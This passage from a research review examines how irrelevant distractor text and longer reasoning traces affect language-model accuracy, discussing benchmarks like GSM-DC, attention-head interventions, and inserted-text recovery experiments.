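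If the model switched between right and wrong answers at constant rates, its accuracy on a question would move steadily toward one level, so this alone can't explain why accuracy rises and then falls. Either the rates change as the prompts accumulate, or the model quickly corrects its answers to some questions and slowly loses correct answers to others.

Inserting "Wait" lengthens the thinking, but it also hints that something is wrong. One hint may lead a model to find a real mistake. After several, the model could reasonably conclude that a correct answer is wrong.

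*Reasoning Shift* includes a version of this test with irrelevant text. The researchers took finished traces on the olympiad problems, all written with Shakespeare in the prompt, and added "Wait, let's check everything again." to the end. They then had the model continue with Shakespeare either kept in the prompt or removed.

| Model | Original accuracy, with Shakespeare | After the extra check, Shakespeare kept | After the extra check, Shakespeare removed |
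|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 67.0% | 68.3% | 71.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 67.8% | 68.5% | 69.3% |

More thinking helped slightly in all four cases. With the Shakespeare text left in, the gains were about five problems out of 400 for Gemma and three for Qwen, which is weak evidence of a benefit but better evidence against a large harm from a single extra check. Gemma gained much more when the researchers removed the irrelevant text, which suggests that the text made Gemma's checking less effective. But these models dismissed the Shakespeare text easily, and a riddle about fruit might distract them again each time they reconsidered.

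The studies differ in how many alternative explanations they exclude:

| Study | What makes some thinking longer | Difficulty controlled? | Can early confusion explain the result? | Distractors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gema and colleagues, requested budgets | The prompt | Yes | No, unless the wording causes it | Yes |
| Gema and colleagues, natural length | Variation between attempts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
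| Lee and colleagues | Variation between attempts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Zhai and colleagues | Variation between attempts and problems | No | Yes | No |
| He and colleagues, sampled answers | Variation between attempts | Mostly | Yes | No |
| *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* | A wordier version of the same plan | Yes | No | No |
| *Does Thinking More always Help?* | Repeated prompts to continue | Yes | No, unless the prompts cause it | No |
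| *Reasoning Shift*, extra check | One prompt to continue | Yes | No, unless the prompt causes it | Yes |

### An experiment that would settle it

A decisive experiment would assign the length of thinking at random and keep the prompt the same. With an open-weight model, the experimenter can control the length without instructing the model to think more or less. Closing the thinking section at the assigned point and making the model answer shortens a trace. Blocking the token that ends the thinking lengthens one, because the model has to keep writing. Blocking that token may still produce some unnatural text, but it adds no hint that the answer is wrong or that the question is hard.

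In the invented example, the model is right 86% of the time overall, and its confused attempts are the long ones. Stopping every attempt at the length of a normal short answer would distinguish two cases that give the same results under the natural design. Accuracy would stay near 86% if the confused attempts were already going wrong by then, but would rise toward 98% if they had the right answer and lost it later.

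Cutting traces at random points would also show when the errors begin. The experimenter would stop a trace at, say, 500 tokens and make the model answer, then let a copy of the same trace continue to its natural end. Comparing the two answers over many traces would show how the additional thinking affects accuracy. It would also show whether the traces that later became long were already less accurate at 500 tokens, as they should be if confusion causes both the length and the errors.

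Zhai and colleagues cut traces after each step, made the model answer, and found the earliest step after which it answered correctly. In six of their eight combinations of model and benchmark, the first step was enough for at least half of the traces. But they tested only traces that ended in a correct answer, so their results don't show how often thinking longer turns a right answer into a wrong one. Measuring that would require the same test on traces that ended in a wrong answer.

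They also prove that a reward based only on the final answer gives a model no reason to stop thinking. The proof assumes that each step either advances the solution or does nothing, and never undoes earlier progress. It therefore explains why traces become long, but it can't show whether length causes errors.

To test distraction in particular, the experimenter would run each problem alone, with a distractor, and with harmless filler of the same length. If longer thinking makes distraction worse, extra thinking should lower accuracy more with the distractor than in the other two versions. The distractors should include riddles or code as well as text that models dismiss easily, because existing results differ so much between these two kinds.

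Anyone with enough computing power could run this on R1 or the Qwen models. But the clearest decline under requested budgets came from Claude models, so the most informative version would probably need Anthropic's help. A simpler substitute is to keep the prompt fixed and vary the built-in effort setting. That would remove the wording problem, but a higher effort setting may change how a model reasons, not just how long.

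## What happens inside the reasoning when a model is distracted

Whether extra thinking does harm depends partly on what a model does with a distractor between reading it and giving an answer. Suppose an invented problem mentions that a train ticket costs $40 and a sandwich on the train costs $9, then asks what two tickets cost. A distracted model could go wrong in four steps:

1. It reads the price of the sandwich, which can then influence the tokens it writes.
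2. It writes the price into its reasoning trace as something that might matter, perhaps wondering whether each passenger buys a sandwich.
3. It builds on that premise and gets $98.
4. It either notices that the question is only about tickets and returns to $80, or keeps $98 as its answer.

Opus 4's trace about the two games followed this course. But a distractor can affect an answer without appearing in the trace, as seems to have happened with NoisyBench's question about the lawyer and the bartender.

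### Problems built as graphs

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, created the GSM-DC benchmark to measure how often models build on irrelevant quantities. Each problem starts as a graph of quantities, with arrows showing which ones determine which others. A program picks a path through the graph to the answer, then adds a chosen number of distractor quantities. Arrows can run from the path to a distractor but never back, so a distractor can't change the answer. The program then uses templates to turn the graph into sentences and shuffles the relevant and irrelevant ones together.

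In one problem, the Arts Campus has 3 T&T Supermarkets, and the Science Park has one more Zion Market than that. The Arts Campus has four times as many Meat Markets as the Science Park has Zion Markets. The question is how many Meat Markets the Arts Campus has. The Science Park has 4 Zion Markets, so the answer is 16. (The benchmark records 16 as 1, because it keeps only the remainder after dividing by 5.) One distractor gives the number of supermarkets on another campus. Another defines the number of Seafood Supermarkets as the sum of the three quantities in the solution, so a model that calculates everything it can will calculate that too.

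The benchmark scores the written solution as well as the answer. Path accuracy requires the solution to use every quantity it needs and no others, even if the numbers are wrong, so a solution that uses the irrelevant Seafood Supermarkets fails. Step accuracy also requires every equation to be correct, so a solution that uses the right quantities but writes 4 × 4 = 15 passes on path accuracy and fails on step accuracy.

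The team tested six models, none described as reasoning-trained, and put five worked examples in each prompt. On five-step problems, raising the number of distractors from 1 to 15 lowered step accuracy from 43% to 19% for Grok-3-Beta and from 26% to 2% for GPT-4.1. Final-answer accuracy also fell but stayed relatively high, which the researchers attribute to the answer format the models learned from the examples. Some models may also have calculated an irrelevant quantity without using it, which fails the path test but does no harm.

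The researchers describe the growth in errors with a power law, in which *E* is the error rate and *m* is the number of distractors:

*E* ∝ *m*^δ

For Grok-3-Beta, they report that δ rises from about 0.11 on two-step problems to 0.49 on five-step ones, and conclude that distractors do more harm in longer problems. But the larger exponent doesn't fit the step accuracy above. Grok's error rate was 57% with one distractor, so an exponent of 0.49 would put it above 100% with four. The error rates at 1 and 15 distractors imply an exponent of about 0.13. Errors do grow with the number of distractors, but the exponents are too unreliable to show how much problem length matters.

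### Wrong paths and wrong sums

The evidence on whether distractors also cause miscalculations comes from one small model, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters. Researchers trained one copy on problems without distractors and another on problems with them, then tested both on problems that had distractors and up to 15 steps.

| Training problems | Right path | Right path and arithmetic | Right-path solutions with an arithmetic error |
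|---|---|---|---|
| Without distractors | 41.3% | 35.9% | 13% |
| With distractors | 74.7% | 73.2% | 2% |

Most failures came from choosing a wrong path. The copy of the model trained without distractors failed 64.1% of the problems, and in 58.7% it had already chosen a wrong path. Its step accuracy was 82% when the test problems contained no distractors.

The researchers conclude from the difference in the last column that distractors disrupt arithmetic too. But the two copies were trained differently, which could have affected their arithmetic in other ways. A better test would compare one copy's arithmetic errors in right-path solutions to problems with and without distractors.

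### Attention and uncertainty

Attention determines how much information a language model takes from each earlier token when it computes the next one. Output entropy measures how widely the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. It is near zero when one token is almost certain and higher when several are plausible.

Lee and colleagues measured attention in Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning-trained model, on counting questions from Gema and colleagues. One question includes the sentence "You have a cat and a dog" and, as a distractor, a probability about the animals' weights. Strong attention to the distractor was far more common when the model answered wrongly than when it answered correctly.

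We would expect this if the distractor caused the errors, but there are other explanations. A model that is already going to use the distractor's weights in its calculation has to attend to them, so the attention could be a result of the mistake. The wrong answers may also come disproportionately from prompts with more distractor text to attend to. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a model sometimes attends to a distractor to identify and dismiss it. Attention weights show which text a model attended to, but not what information it used from that text or whether that information changed the answer. Testing whether the distractor caused the errors requires changing the model's input and checking whether its answer changes.

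The team added between zero and ten hard negatives to each question and used entropy to measure uncertainty, which rose steadily with the number added. Because the team controlled that number, the extra text must have caused the rise. However, the final score uses the ten highest token entropies in an answer, and a longer answer has more chances to contain high values. Hard negatives tend to lengthen answers, so some of the rise may reflect length.

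Entropy is also an imperfect measure of confidence in the answer, since a model can split its probability between "so" and "therefore" while strongly favoring one result. The experiment also doesn't show that uncertainty causes mistakes because, like the perplexity analysis of DistractionIF, it measures the model's probabilities without testing what happens when they change. Akimitsu found that wrong derivations were about as coherent as usual, which suggests that distraction doesn't always make a model's reasoning incoherent.

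### Blocking what the model reads

In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) changed what five open models read and measured the effect. The models were GPT-2 XL and versions of Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Pythia with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. All five are base models, trained to predict text but given no reasoning training. The experiments therefore concern how a distractor affects the computation of each token, and give little evidence about how a model deals with one over a long reasoning trace.

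In one example, the prompt is "The capital of Germany is". Putting "Computers are useful." in front of it lowers the model's raw score for "Berlin", even though the added sentence doesn't suggest another capital.

To find out why, the researchers examined attention heads, the units that read earlier tokens and add information from them to the model's internal state. They looked for what they call intrusion heads, which attended to the irrelevant sentence and contributed less to the right answer than they did without it. Information these heads took from the sentence promoted words related to computers but barely reduced support for "Berlin". Most of the lost support came from weaker contributions from the question itself. The distractor seems to have made these heads worse at using the relevant text, without supplying a competing answer. This breakdown is based on calculated contributions,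 which Kukreja and colleagues acknowledge are not causal evidence.

To test whether these heads cause the drop in accuracy, researchers blocked about ten of them, roughly 1% of the total, from reading the context when the model computes its next token. This recovered 57% of the accuracy lost to distractors, averaged over two sets of math problems and two sets of questions about documents. The researchers chose the heads on a simple factual task and kept the same ones throughout, so the result isn't due to picking new heads for each test.

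The recovery is less consistent than it appears from the average. On the simpler factual task, blocking intrusion heads made the right answer more likely in Mistral, Pythia and GPT-2 XL, had no clear effect in Qwen, and made the right answer less likely in Llama when the irrelevant passage was long. The average also falls to about 52% if it uses the appendix's figure for medical questions, which covers only the conditions where the researchers tried every intervention.

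Another intervention recovered 97.6% of the loss by replacing the model's internal state at the position where it computes the next token with the state from the same prompt without the distractor. The high recovery is not very surprising, because in three of the four models the researchers made the replacement at layer 30 of 32, where the state from the clean prompt already contains most of the information about what the model would have answered.

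In a further experiment, the researchers replaced the information that the heads could read from the irrelevant passage with information from neutral filler. This made the right answer more likely in Mistral, Pythia and GPT-2 XL, although the share of attention going to the passage changed by at most half a percentage point. Attention weights can therefore be misleading, because the harm depended on what the heads read from the passage.

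In the test closest to reasoning, two of the base models wrote a chain of thought for problems from GSM-IC, whose arithmetic problems each contain one irrelevant sentence.

| Model | Correct without distractor | Correct with distractor | With distractor, about ten heads blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 66% | 38% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 47% | 59% |

Reasoning-trained models start as base models, so both may have similar attention heads. But blocking those heads might help less once a model has copied the distractor into a long reasoning trace, because the copy could still influence its answer.

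### Irrelevant text inside the trace

Two teams inserted irrelevant text into the traces of reasoning-trained models to test what the models do with it. They reached nearly opposite conclusions.

In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) inserted all or part of a solution to a different question at the start of a model's thinking, then let the model continue. Their main tests used models of 7 to 70 billion parameters distilled from DeepSeek R1. The large models almost always recognized, when asked directly, that such a passage addressed the wrong question, but their accuracy fell sharply when the same passage opened their own thinking. When the inserted text was only the first tenth of an irrelevant solution, the smallest model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest.

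The team then read 30 failures and 30 successes from the largest model. In 28 of the failures, the model continued the irrelevant line of thought. It checked its work in 29 of the 30 failures, but it checked details within the wrong problem and never detected that it was working on the wrong one. It did detect this in 16 of the successes. Rechecking can therefore fail to remove a distractor because the model checks its calculations but not whether they are relevant.

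von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, found that models usually recover. They took correct traces from nine reasoning-trained models, cut them at points from 10% to 90% of the way through, and altered the last step before the cut. Some alterations replaced it with a random Wikipedia paragraph or the opening of an unrelated chain of thought. Each model then continued its own trace eight times. In most conditions, nearly all problems still got the right answer in at least five of the eight attempts. Earlier interruptions did more harm, and larger models generally recovered better.

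The main difference is probably that the irrelevant passage was the only thinking the model had to continue from in the earlier experiment, whereas in the later one it had usually already worked on the right problem and could return to it. The later experiment also used only problems that every model had solved, which made recovery easier.

Ordinary distractors are like the later experiment in one respect, because a model usually starts using them after it has begun work on the right problem. But a Wikipedia paragraph in the middle of an algebra problem is easier for a model to reject than a premise it reached through its own reasoning. The models also generally recovered from wrong steps and false mathematical facts written to fit the problem, so resembling the problem wasn't enough on its own to make a distractor work.

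Recovering from irrelevant or misleading insertions took much more reasoning, sometimes making traces more than 200% longer. The researchers inserted the text themselves, so it must have caused the extra length, and most of these longer traces still reached the right answer. This is direct evidence that a long trace can be a sign of a model recovering from a distraction.

von Recum and colleagues also link recovery to expressions of doubt, such as "wait". Paraphrasing a trace removed many of these expressions and lowered accuracy, but it changed the rest of the wording as well, so the missing doubt may not have been the cause.

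When Lee and colleagues added a reward for picking out the useful information in the prompt, distraction appeared in fewer reasoning traces as training went on. With hard negatives in the prompt, each of the three models tested had an average score about 2 points higher than after training that rewarded only correct answers. The small gain suggests that finding the right source helps, though the extra reward could also have improved other parts of the reasoning.

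### Which steps have causal evidence

| Step | Causal evidence | Evidence from correlations only |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the distractor | Blocking about ten heads recovers part of the lost accuracy in base models (Kukreja and colleagues) | A reasoning-trained model attends more to distractors when it answers wrongly (Lee and colleagues) |
| Taking it up as a premise | None that isolates this step | Published traces in which a model takes up a distractor and then answers wrongly |
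| Building on it | Adding distractors lowers the accuracy of written solutions, in models not described as reasoning-trained (Yang, Huang and colleagues) | Published traces, as above |
| Dropping or keeping it | Inserting irrelevant text changes accuracy and length in reasoning-trained models (Yang, Lee and colleagues; von Recum and colleagues) | Expressions of doubt often accompany recovery |

Hard negatives also cause higher entropy in reasoning-trained models, but the link from that uncertainty to wrong answers is only a correlation.

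The least tested step is the one where a reasoning-trained model starts using a distractor in its reasoning on its own. Researchers could test it by finding the sentence in a trace where this happens, deleting it and everything after it, and having the model continue from a new sentence that dismisses the distractor. If this raised accuracy more than restarting from the same point without the new sentence, using the distractor would be a cause of the error.
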